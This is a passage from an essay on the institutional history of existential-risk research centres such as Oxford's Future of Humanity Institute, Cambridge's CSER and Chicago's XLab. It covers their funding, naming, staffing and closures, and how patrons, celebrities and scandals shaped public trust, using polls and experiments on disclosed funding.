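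FHI published at least eight versions of its mission on its website. In 2005 it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". By October 2008, as its first three years were ending, it wanted to bring "excellent scholarship" to "big picture questions for humanity". Sandberg calls this version blander. It was also closer to how universities describe themselves, which may have helped FHI, since it needed its host university to keep it. Sandberg doesn't give this as the reason for the change.

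In 2016 the institute said it pursued questions that were critically important, unduly neglected and open to some useful new insight. Effective altruists rank causes by nearly the same three tests, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the institute a year later. The staff probably believed in these tests before there was a large grant to win, because several of them were effective altruists and they had been discussing how to set priorities since the institute's early days.

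Sandberg thinks the institute's goals stayed fairly clear throughout. The stated goals were broad enough to cover human enhancement, insurance and AI, so the staff could change subject without changing them. None of the versions he quotes contains the words "existential risk" or mentions philosophy, the discipline of the faculty that employed the staff.

CSER did have "existential risk" in its name, but its researchers soon used other words when they applied for money or advertised for students.

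| Year | Title | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A New Science of Existential Risk | European Research Council, which turned it down |
| 2015 | Managing Extreme Technological Risk | Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded it |
| 2019 | A Science of Global Risk | Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded it |
| 2025 | Master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience | Students |

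The project summary in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* mentions asteroids and nuclear war only as familiar dangers. It focuses on new technologies that might give a few people the power to cause a catastrophe or, with AI, "take it out of our hands altogether". The researchers promised scientific papers and practical results, including better ways of managing such risks, but the foundation listed the grant under "Other Charitable Purposes".

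The 2019 title replaces "existential" with "global" but is otherwise almost the same as the 2013 one. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* defines global risks as those whose impact no single region or industry can contain, and gives pandemics and the loss of biodiversity as examples. This definition includes events far less severe than extinction. COVID-19, which began to spread just as the project started, easily qualified, as did the volcanic eruptions that Lara Mani and her colleagues wrote about in 2021, which a strict longtermist might have ignored. The new name suited what CSER's researchers were doing, but it is hard to say whether they chose it to please the foundation or because their interests had widened.

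The University of Cambridge's 2024 advertisement *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* sought two people to lead a new master's degree, which it described as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in "Existential Risk Studies". But the university named the degree Global Risk and Resilience, and it calls the field "global risk studies" on its current course page. The careers website Prospects still uses the older phrase.

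The milder title probably helps graduates who apply to a ministry or an insurance company. Britain's government already had a strategy for resilience, and FHI's staff had helped write a report on it in 2021. SETI's experience suggests that a new name helps most when it connects a subject with something people already want to fund, as "technosignatures" eventually did.

### Cambridge's new institute

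In November 2023 Cambridge created an Institute for Technology and Humanity out of three centres: CSER, the Leverhulme centre that CSER's staff had helped to set up, and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, although its staff include computer scientists and roboticists. The institute describes itself as a home for the three centres and a "useful umbrella structure". At about the same time, Oxford's philosophy faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.

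Oxford had relied on its philosophy faculty, but Cambridge created an institute for people from several disciplines and let it run degrees. When CSER joined the institute, the Leverhulme centre's master's course in AI ethics was already in its fourth year, so CSER had colleagues who knew how to start one. CSER's own degree took its first students in 2025. It covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics and disasters, and draws on fields such as geography, environmental science and international relations, according to the University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*.

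A degree gives a university new reasons to keep a centre open, because students pay fees and somebody has to teach them until they finish. The Climatic Research Unit at East Anglia has long had a similar advantage. But CSER had no degree of its own for its first thirteen years, so teaching can't explain how it survived until 2025.

Permanent posts can't explain it either. When the University of Cambridge advertised the two assistant professorships in 2024, it had funding for only four years. It advertised another in *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, with funding for three years "in the first instance". The teaching associate who supports the course is also on a fixed-term contract. These people do much of what permanent lecturers do, and the university may well extend their contracts, but they do not yet have permanent jobs.

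CSER seems to have survived because it had several funders and friends elsewhere in Cambridge. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge charity, with matching money from other donors. They thanked ten patrons by name, including Templeton, the Future of Life Institute and the Grantham Foundation, which supports environmental work. In their view, the money turned CSER from a "start-up" into an established part of the university. Like Keeling, CSER could probably have lost one patron and carried on.

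CSER also ran joint projects with a biosecurity group at St Catharine's College and with the Leverhulme centre. Sandberg admits that FHI's staff put too little effort into such relationships. But nobody knows whether Cambridge would have funded CSER if the donors had left, so the comparison shows only that Cambridge was willing to host a centre that brought its own money.

### Who leads CSER and who pays for it in 2026

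S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war and collective action, has directed CSER since March 2025. The previous director, the historian Matthew Connelly, arrived in July 2023 and stayed less than two years, although the Future of Life Institute had helped to fund five years of the post. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* gives Amadae's title as Professor of International and Global History, which was Connelly's title at Columbia University and may have come with the job at CSER.

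The best evidence that CSER is becoming permanent is a gift from Carl Feinberg, a friend of Rees who made a fortune in software. According to the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Feinberg gave a multi-million-dollar sum to endow a Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk. A university invests an endowment and spends the returns, so the post need not end when a grant does. If Cambridge spent 4 per cent of a $5 million endowment each year, it would have $200,000, which might pay for a professor but not for a centre.

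Rees called the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University", so he evidently did not think the centre was permanent yet. Feinberg had learned of CSER through Rees and asked to include Rees's name in the post's title. More than ten years after CSER opened, its most durable post still came from a donor's admiration for Rees, who had made his reputation in astronomy.

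Other money is for narrower purposes. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, funds Evidence Exchange, a programme that aims to help civil servants access research. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertised a job on the programme at CSER. The work is useful to a centre that wants governments to listen, but it is not research on catastrophes. The Grantham Foundation has also paid for a researcher on environmental risk, and the university still asks the public for donations.

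Cambridge is now adding a doctorate in the field. According to the university's page for the degree, applications opened in September 2026 for students starting in October 2027. Students who finish the master's course can also apply for a doctorate in another faculty, but supervisors and examiners there may expect them to become geographers or political scientists. A doctorate in the field itself could train people to teach the subject elsewhere.

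The short contracts could make supervision difficult. An assistant professor who started in September 2026 with three years of funding would run out of it in the summer of 2029. A student who starts in October 2027 and takes three years will finish in the autumn of 2030. Unless Cambridge finds more money, that student will need another supervisor for the last year. The university expects experts from many of its disciplines to supervise, which would solve the problem but leave the new degree dependent on other departments.

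### A smaller start at Chicago

The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), formerly the Chicago School of Existential Risk, began mostly with students. The Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023) records a grant of $380,000 for a postdoctoral fellowship, undergraduate courses and a summer research programme. The organisers hoped these would interest enough students and professors for Chicago to offer a minor, or secondary subject, in existential risk studies. They expected to need active research groups led by professors first.

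XLab belongs to the University of Chicago's Physical Sciences Division, and the university's 2026 job advertisement *Second Look Program Lead* lists it under the Enrico Fermi Institute. Physics is a fairly natural host, since Chicago's physicists have worried about nuclear weapons ever since some of them helped to build the first ones. *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, an article in Physics Today, describes both XLab and CSER as having teams that include physicists, epidemiologists and political scientists.

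Starting with students costs little, and professors who take part can keep their jobs in physics if the laboratory closes. But XLab still needs donors, and some of them care mainly about AI. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* (2025) lists a grant of $244,728 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the summer fellowship, one of two grants totaling $380,800. Students could work on AI or other existential risks, but the money came through a call for projects that would prepare people to deal with advanced AI. A student who wanted to study volcanoes could therefore benefit from a grant intended mainly for people preparing to work on AI.

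Three years after the first grant, the university still described XLab's courses as "curricular development efforts". New subjects normally develop this slowly at universities.

### How unusual FHI's trouble was

There is good evidence that people who cross disciplines find it harder to win public grants. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined all 18,476 proposals, including those that failed, to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014 across the sciences, arts and humanities.

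Bromham and her colleagues gave each proposal a score for "interdisciplinary distance", which depends on how different its fields are and how evenly it is divided among them. A project split equally between philosophy and microbiology would score higher than one split between two branches of philosophy, or one that was nine-tenths philosophy and one-tenth microbiology. The higher the score, the less likely the council was to fund the project. This remained true after they allowed for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

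The interdisciplinary proposals may simply have been worse, since writing them required mastering more than one subject. Bammer (2016), in *Is Peer Review an Achilles Heel for Interdisciplinary Work?*, asks instead whether the reviewers were competent to judge them. Competent, unbiased reviewers could also produce the result. Suppose a proposal needs approval from two reviewers, each of whom approves one proposal in three. A third of proposals will pass if the reviewers come from the same field and always agree, but only a ninth will if they come from different fields and their opinions are unrelated.

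The European Research Council's rejection of CSER's application fits this pattern, although one case proves nothing. FHI's history fits it less well. Private donors spared the institute most of the competition for public grants, and by 2018 it had more money than it could spend. It failed at the next stage, when it needed a faculty to appoint people.

The closure of University College London's Institute of Advanced Studies in July 2026 shows how vulnerable such centres are even without a dispute. The institute opened in 2015 and, according to Times Higher Education, hosted several dozen research fellows but only a handful of permanent academics. It also housed more than 20 research centres and networks. In the announcement, it described itself as a "utopian island", unprotected "in a sea of hard facts and numbers". The university's faculties are supposed to find new ways to support work across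 disciplines, so the departments will outlast the institute and decide how much of that work they want.

FHI was vulnerable for the same reason, as a centre with few permanent staff in a university organised by discipline. Its closure was unusual mainly because the centre still had money and a willing donor.

### AI researchers leave the universities

FHI's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. It could then recruit people whether or not philosophers recognised their credentials, but it gave up the university's name and the ability to admit doctoral students through its host. Sandberg says it has had great success since. He is judging former colleagues, but the team survived after FHI closed, which lends some support to its decision to leave.

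Technical AI safety researchers had further reasons to leave universities. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes how research moved to companies and nonprofits. By 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas less than ten years earlier academics could have trained a language model on a handful of specialised chips. Companies also paid more. The average computer science doctoral student received about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

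Researchers who left also wanted to move faster. Even a quick academic conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that three months in AI was like three years elsewhere. Someone who expects AI to surpass people within a few years has little reason to wait for peer review. Nonprofits could publish online immediately, and interested colleagues often gave detailed comments within days.

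Researchers who joined AI companies gave up some independence. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything that might embarrass the company. Researchers avoided projects they thought they couldn't publish. Another former researcher said that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. Both spoke anonymously, and other companies may behave differently. University departments, however, seldom have that kind of control over their professors' papers.

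Nonprofits are free of company censorship but often rely on a few donors. Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including some in universities. Nonprofits also hear less from people outside their circle. David Krueger, an AI professor at Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary venues. They commonly told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

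Some language researchers complain that newcomers to AI safety rediscover methods that already exist. Referees might have caught this, though referees in computer science are overworked and some now leave the reviewing to chatbots. FHI's early staff resented having to write for academics who did not share their interests. Doing so took time from their main questions, but it also forced them to explain their ideas to people who might know something they did not.

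*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, takes a more favourable view of the arrangement. It describes AI safety as a "space between fields" that connects universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. The paper maps who works with whom and finds that people with mixed credentials link the academic and commercial parts. It treats the field's ambiguities as productive, where others might see immaturity or deception. If so, AI safety may not need its own department.

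But people can work between institutions only while some of those institutions employ them. Universities still train many of the researchers and can do work that companies have little incentive to do. For example, XLab's new programme, Second Look, repeats influential AI safety studies to check whether the results hold. Seven fellows took part in its ten-week pilot in 2026, which is a very small check on a field of this size.

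Researchers who study dangers other than AI have fewer places to work. AI companies will hire people to test their models, and may hire people to write about regulating them, but no comparable industry recruits people to study volcanic winters or the collapse of states. For these researchers, a three-year contract at a university may still be the best job available.

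## How patrons and famous supporters affected public trust

Existential risk researchers can do little about a danger unless people outside the university pay attention to it. Those people may doubt that the danger is real, or they may believe it is real but distrust the researchers. Even if they accept the warning and trust the researchers, officials may still do nothing. A rich patron or a famous supporter can help with one of these problems and make another worse.

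### How many people believe in the danger

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 38 per cent of American adults were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The combined 73 per cent includes people who think the danger is remote but worth some worry. The poll also took place soon after well-publicised warnings about rogue AI agents.

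Other questions have produced much lower figures. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race. This figure covers any technology but is lower than the one for AI alone, probably because more people worry about what could happen than about what will. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27 per cent of whom thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent of all the voters, and 2 in every 27 of those who thought extinction likely, put AI among their two most important issues.

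Surveys show the direction of public opinion about AI more clearly than its strength. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys about AI in general and found more negative than positive answers in all of them, although many people chose a middle answer when they could.

### Why the polls say little about the centres

None of these pollsters asked about the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) or any similar centre, and most respondents had probably never heard of one. A person can worry about AI because of a film, a news report or a conversation with a chatbot. Very worried people may also blame AI researchers for the danger. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and about the same share feared for human survival.

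*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring trust in researchers. National samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 American adults rated scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities. The last column of the table gives the gap between liberals' and conservatives' ratings on all 13 together.

| Scientists | Trustworthy | Competent | Political gap |
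|---|---|---|---|
| AI scientists (2025) | 2.97 | 3.65 | 0.28 |
| Scientists in general (2025) | 3.56 | 3.91 | 0.85 |
| Climate scientists (2023) | 3.62 | 3.83 | 1.32 |

Americans considered AI scientists fairly competent but trusted them less than the other scientists they were asked about. AI scientists got their lowest score for the unintended consequences of their work. Existential risk researchers worry about those consequences too, but the score doesn't show whether the public agrees with them, because "AI scientists" includes both those who build the systems and those who warn about them. A low score could mean that people distrust the builders and would welcome independent critics, or that they distrust everyone connected with AI.

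### The field's most famous supporters

Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk probably did more than any academic paper to get the risk of extinction from AI into the news. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December Hawking, who like Musk was on CSER's advisory board, told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The following month Gates said he did not understand why some people were not concerned.

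Ten years later, journalists were still using Musk's name to explain the field. When Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), The Guardian ran the headline *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024). The article mentioned that Gates, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had all written blurbs for Bostrom's book. The Oxford Times opened its report with Musk's funding. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* (2024) listed Musk first among the institute's funders, ahead of the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute.

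FHI's other donors included Open Philanthropy, which had given it nearly £15 million. Musk had given about £1 million in 2015, through the Future of Life Institute. The journalists were right that he was a backer, and they had good reason to name him because far more readers had heard of him. But he was much more divisive in 2024 than when he made the gift, and people who disliked him now had a reason to dislike an institute that owed him little. A university can return a donor's money or finish spending it, but it can't get rid of an endorsement in either way.

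Famous supporters also made some people distrust the warning itself. A writer for The Wire Science asked why people who profit from AI were leading the calls to worry about it, or why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One answer was that talking about a hypothetical threat costs companies less than dealing with the harm they already do. The 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday made a similar accusation. As Price quotes it, the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

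The first half of that accusation is plausible, but the second has become less plausible. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. The leaders may not mean it, or may expect rules that hurt their rivals more, but it is an odd request if their warnings were meant to avoid regulation.

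### A donor's fraud

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a few months one of the largest donors to work on existential risk. His foundation started the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for projects on AI, pandemics and the long-term future. By September it had committed about $160 million. FTX ran out of money in November, and the fund's whole staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

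Some grantees lost money they were counting on, and others had to worry that FTX's creditors would demand back what they had already spent. Effective Ventures, the charity that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to return nearly $27 million. William MacAskill, who had advised the fund, wrote that if Bankman-Fried had lied and misused customers' money, he had betrayed MacAskill as well as the customers.

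Bankman-Fried's fraud cast doubt on the judgement of the people who had vouched for him. It had no bearing on whether a pandemic could end civilisation, and his fund lasted too short a time to steer much research. Price and his colleagues at Cambridge had hoped to use a university's good name to give neglected ideas credibility, while effective altruists had put their own reputation behind a donor who presented himself as making money only to give it away. Researchers who had never met him now had to explain a connection with him, only because they worked on subjects his fund supported or had attended the same conferences.

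### A director's email

Two months later, attention turned to FHI's director. In *Apology for an Old Email*, posted on 9 January 2023, Bostrom repudiated a racist message he had written 26 years earlier and said he had first apologised for it within 24 hours. He might have had an easier time if he had stopped there, but he went on to say that unequal access to education and health care was deeply unfair, and that he would leave it to others to debate whether genes contributed to differences in ability between groups. He also raised the question of whether he supported eugenics, answered "No, not as the term is commonly understood", and explained that he favoured wide parental choice in genetic screening.

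According to The Guardian, other academics called this evasive. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words", and EdCentral reported that Oxford condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". The favourable outcome of the university's investigation is known mainly from the extract he added to his apology.

Journalists connected the email with his research. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* pointed out that he had once listed "dysgenic pressures" as an existential threat, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children until the population as a whole became less capable. An astronomer who had sent such an email would have been in just as much trouble personally, but nobody would have searched his papers on galaxies for the same attitudes. FHI's first large project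 had been about human enhancement, so readers could reasonably ask whether the attitudes in the email had affected its research. His apology cited several of his papers on enhancement.

The email and FTX's fraud did more damage because so few people represented the field in public, though neither is evidence about the risks from AI, volcanoes or viruses. Climate science has had its own embarrassments, but it has thousands of researchers, so one person's bad behaviour could not discredit the rest so easily.

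### Student clubs and congressional fellows

Reporters also began to investigate how donors recruited people. In July 2023 the *Washington Post* described a billionaire-backed movement that was recruiting students at Stanford and other elite universities to work on AI risk. As Price recounts, the article called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought its proponents sounded more like a religion than like researchers. That October *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and government agencies.

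Open Philanthropy replied to *Politico* that Horizon was a separate organisation. This is a fair answer to the charge that the foundation was giving orders, but a weaker one to the charge that it influenced who was selected, because a foundation that has chosen a fellowship programme it likes has less need to choose the fellows. Congressional offices were glad to have the help, since few could afford a specialist of their own. But voters had no easy way to learn who was paying the person who briefed their senator.

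Price replied to critics of the field's ideas in general and said little about its funding. He argued that decision-makers often hear a warning amid attacks on the character and motives of those giving it, and that well-designed procedures try to filter out these attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. This is a good rule for a hospital or a space agency, whose experts can check the advice directly, but most of the public can't do that. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* points out that people who hear of a scientific finding seldom see the data or code behind it, so they have to rely on the methods, people or institutions involved. Who paid for the work may be one of the few useful clues they have.

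### Measuring the ocean with sound

In the 1990s, some American oceanographers found that their standing with the Navy did little to help them with the public. They planned to track global warming by timing sound across the Pacific, in a project called Acoustic Thermometry of Ocean Climate (ATOC). Its leader, Walter Munk of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, had worked with the Navy for decades.

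The method needed long distances and therefore loud sounds. Sound takes about 55 minutes to cross 5,000 kilometres of seawater. If the water along the route warms by a hundredth of a degree, the sound travels about 0.045 metres a second faster and arrives roughly a tenth of a second earlier. Over a few kilometres, the difference would have been too small to detect.

Many people who learned of the plan feared that it would deafen whales. Some of the alarm came from confusion about decibels, which scientists measure against a different baseline underwater. The loudspeakers would produce 195 decibels at one metre. In air, 195 decibels would be louder than a jet engine, but 195 decibels underwater is the same intensity as about 133 decibels in air. That is still painfully loud close up, though each loudspeaker needed to emit only about 260 watts of sound.

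The oceanographers could explain the decibel levels but not the effects on whales, since they had never needed to know much about marine life. Issues in Science and Technology, in its review of Naomi Oreskes's history of the period, says that the opposition surprised them and that they failed to produce credible evidence in their defence. The Navy's secrecy had also discouraged them from sharing their work, and relying on one generous sponsor had left them with no practice in dealing with anyone else. The project eventually went ahead from a different site, and the biologists monitoring it found only subtle changes in the whales' behaviour.

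Some of ATOC's opponents could accept global warming and still distrust the people measuring it. Some climate scientists opposed the project because they thought the evidence for warming was already overwhelming. The oceanographers' Navy connection seems to have hurt them more by keeping them away from the people they later had to persuade than by making their motives look bad. Existential risk researchers who talk mainly to their donors and to each other run a similar risk.

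### "Follow the money" in climate science

Opponents of climate policy have attacked researchers over their funding, which came mostly from governments. In November 2009 somebody stole and published thousands of emails from the Climatic Research Unit at East Anglia. In response, the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Bret Stephens wrote in "Climategate: Follow the Money" that the unit's director, Phil Jones, had received or shared about $19 million in research grants between 2000 and 2006. Stephens suggested that climate scientists had a financial interest in raising alarm.

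The grants paid for staff and research rather than making Jones rich, and official inquiries found that the unit's scientists had been honest, though not open enough with their data. The better answer came from a competing team at Berkeley, assembled by the physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the temperature records. Part of the team's funding came from a foundation belonging to Charles Koch, whose fortune came largely from oil. In 2011 the team reported nearly the same warming as other groups had.

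Existential risk researchers would find it hard to defend themselves against charges of bias by pointing to independently funded work. If a critic says that Open Philanthropy's money has inflated estimates of the danger from AI, another team can produce its own estimate with money from someone else. But if the two estimates disagree, no measurement can show which is more accurate.

Muller's result did not end the accusations. Americans' opinions of climate scientists still depend heavily on their politics, which explained 31 per cent of the variation in the ratings that Walter and colleagues collected in 2023. Politics explained only 2 per cent for AI scientists in 2025. Existential risk researchers may therefore have a chance to be heard by both parties, which climate scientists have lost. They would not necessarily lose that chance by taking positions on policy. *Advocacy*, a study based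 on interviews with 47 climate scientists, cites evidence that climate scientists can support widely accepted measures, such as cutting emissions, without losing credibility with the public.

### Experiments on disclosed funding

Researchers have tested how much funding matters by telling people different things about who was behind the same work. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports three such experiments. In the first, 526 Americans read about a planned study of trans fats in food. The experimenters randomly assigned one of 15 possible sets of partners, made up of one or more of Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and a campaigning charity. Participants then judged whether the partners would, for example, use the best evidence or hide unwelcome results.

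In three experiments by Besley and colleagues, people thought a research partnership less fair if it included a company, and this made them less willing to accept its research as a basis for decisions. Besley and colleagues also review earlier experiments, most of which found that disclosing industry funding lowered people's opinion of the research or their trust in the researchers. But disclosure seemed to have little effect on patients' willingness to take part in clinical trials.

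Experts have reacted less consistently. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs, varying each trial's quality and funding, and 269 doctors answered (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2012). When a summary disclosed industry funding, the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were 0.68 times as high as when it mentioned no funding. If half of the doctors would otherwise have been willing, that would reduce the share to about 40 per cent. Disclosure made doctors discount rigorous trials as well as weak ones.

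In a Dutch trial, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, 393 psychiatrists read a research summary with or without a statement that industry had paid for the study. They rated its credibility at 4.64 on average with the statement and 4.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The study's result mattered more, with summaries rated 5.10 when the treatment had failed and 4.29 when it had worked. Perhaps the psychiatrists already assumed that companies pay for most drug trials, and were suspicious only when the results were favorable.

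These experiments suggest that a patron with something to sell usually reduces trust in researchers but seldom eliminates it. They are weak evidence about existential risk research because none of them tested a philanthropist. It is unclear whether people would see a technology billionaire who pays for warnings about technology as an interested party or as a man acting against his own interest. Americans do not seem to object to company money as such. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52 per cent of 2,519 adults supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 46.5 per cent for federal funding. But people may want companies to pay for research without believing its findings.

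Someone could test this cheaply by giving people the same warning about AI and varying its stated source (Cambridge, a company or a campaign group) and its stated funder (Musk, a research council or none named).

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of existential risk research often say that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading false information or repeating prejudices in decisions about jobs and loans. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about extinction, others read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in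 the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction regardless of what they had read.

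One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four of 69 would pass an uncorrected test by chance alone. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance.

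The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make ordinary readers forget about deepfakes, but they did not measure what years of such coverage might do. They also do not settle the wider complaint that existential risk diverts money and attention from present harms. Readers can worry about both, but a foundation has limited money and a minister has limited time for AI.

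Some campaigners worry instead that extinction does not hold people's attention at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want the public to demand better control of AI, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting campaigns. They find that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Most of Jain's voters did not make AI a priority, whether or not they expected extinction, which is consistent with this argument.

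### When officials listen

Officials began to discuss extinction from AI in 2023. That May, leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They were warning about their own field, which made them harder to dismiss than a cosmologist or a software billionaire. By the autumn the president of the European Commission had raised the subject in the European Parliament, and in November the British government held an international summit on AI safety.

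Patrons and famous supporters did not convince everyone. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers. The committee still thought catastrophe too plausible to rule out.

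By October 2026, according to Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, and 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. Two-thirds disapproved of how President Trump was handling it. SETI's scientists had lost their funding partly because of the "giggle factor", but by then few people ridiculed the risk from AI. Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage, and neither public concern nor the leaders of AI companies had persuaded him otherwise. Climate scientists met a similar difficulty, if Joshua Howe is right that they expected agreement about the facts to produce action.

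Trust in researchers may matter more once governments decide to act. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. University centres could help write those standards and check that companies meet them. But the public already distrusts the founders of AI companies, and a centre that depended on their gifts would have trouble convincing people that it was independent.
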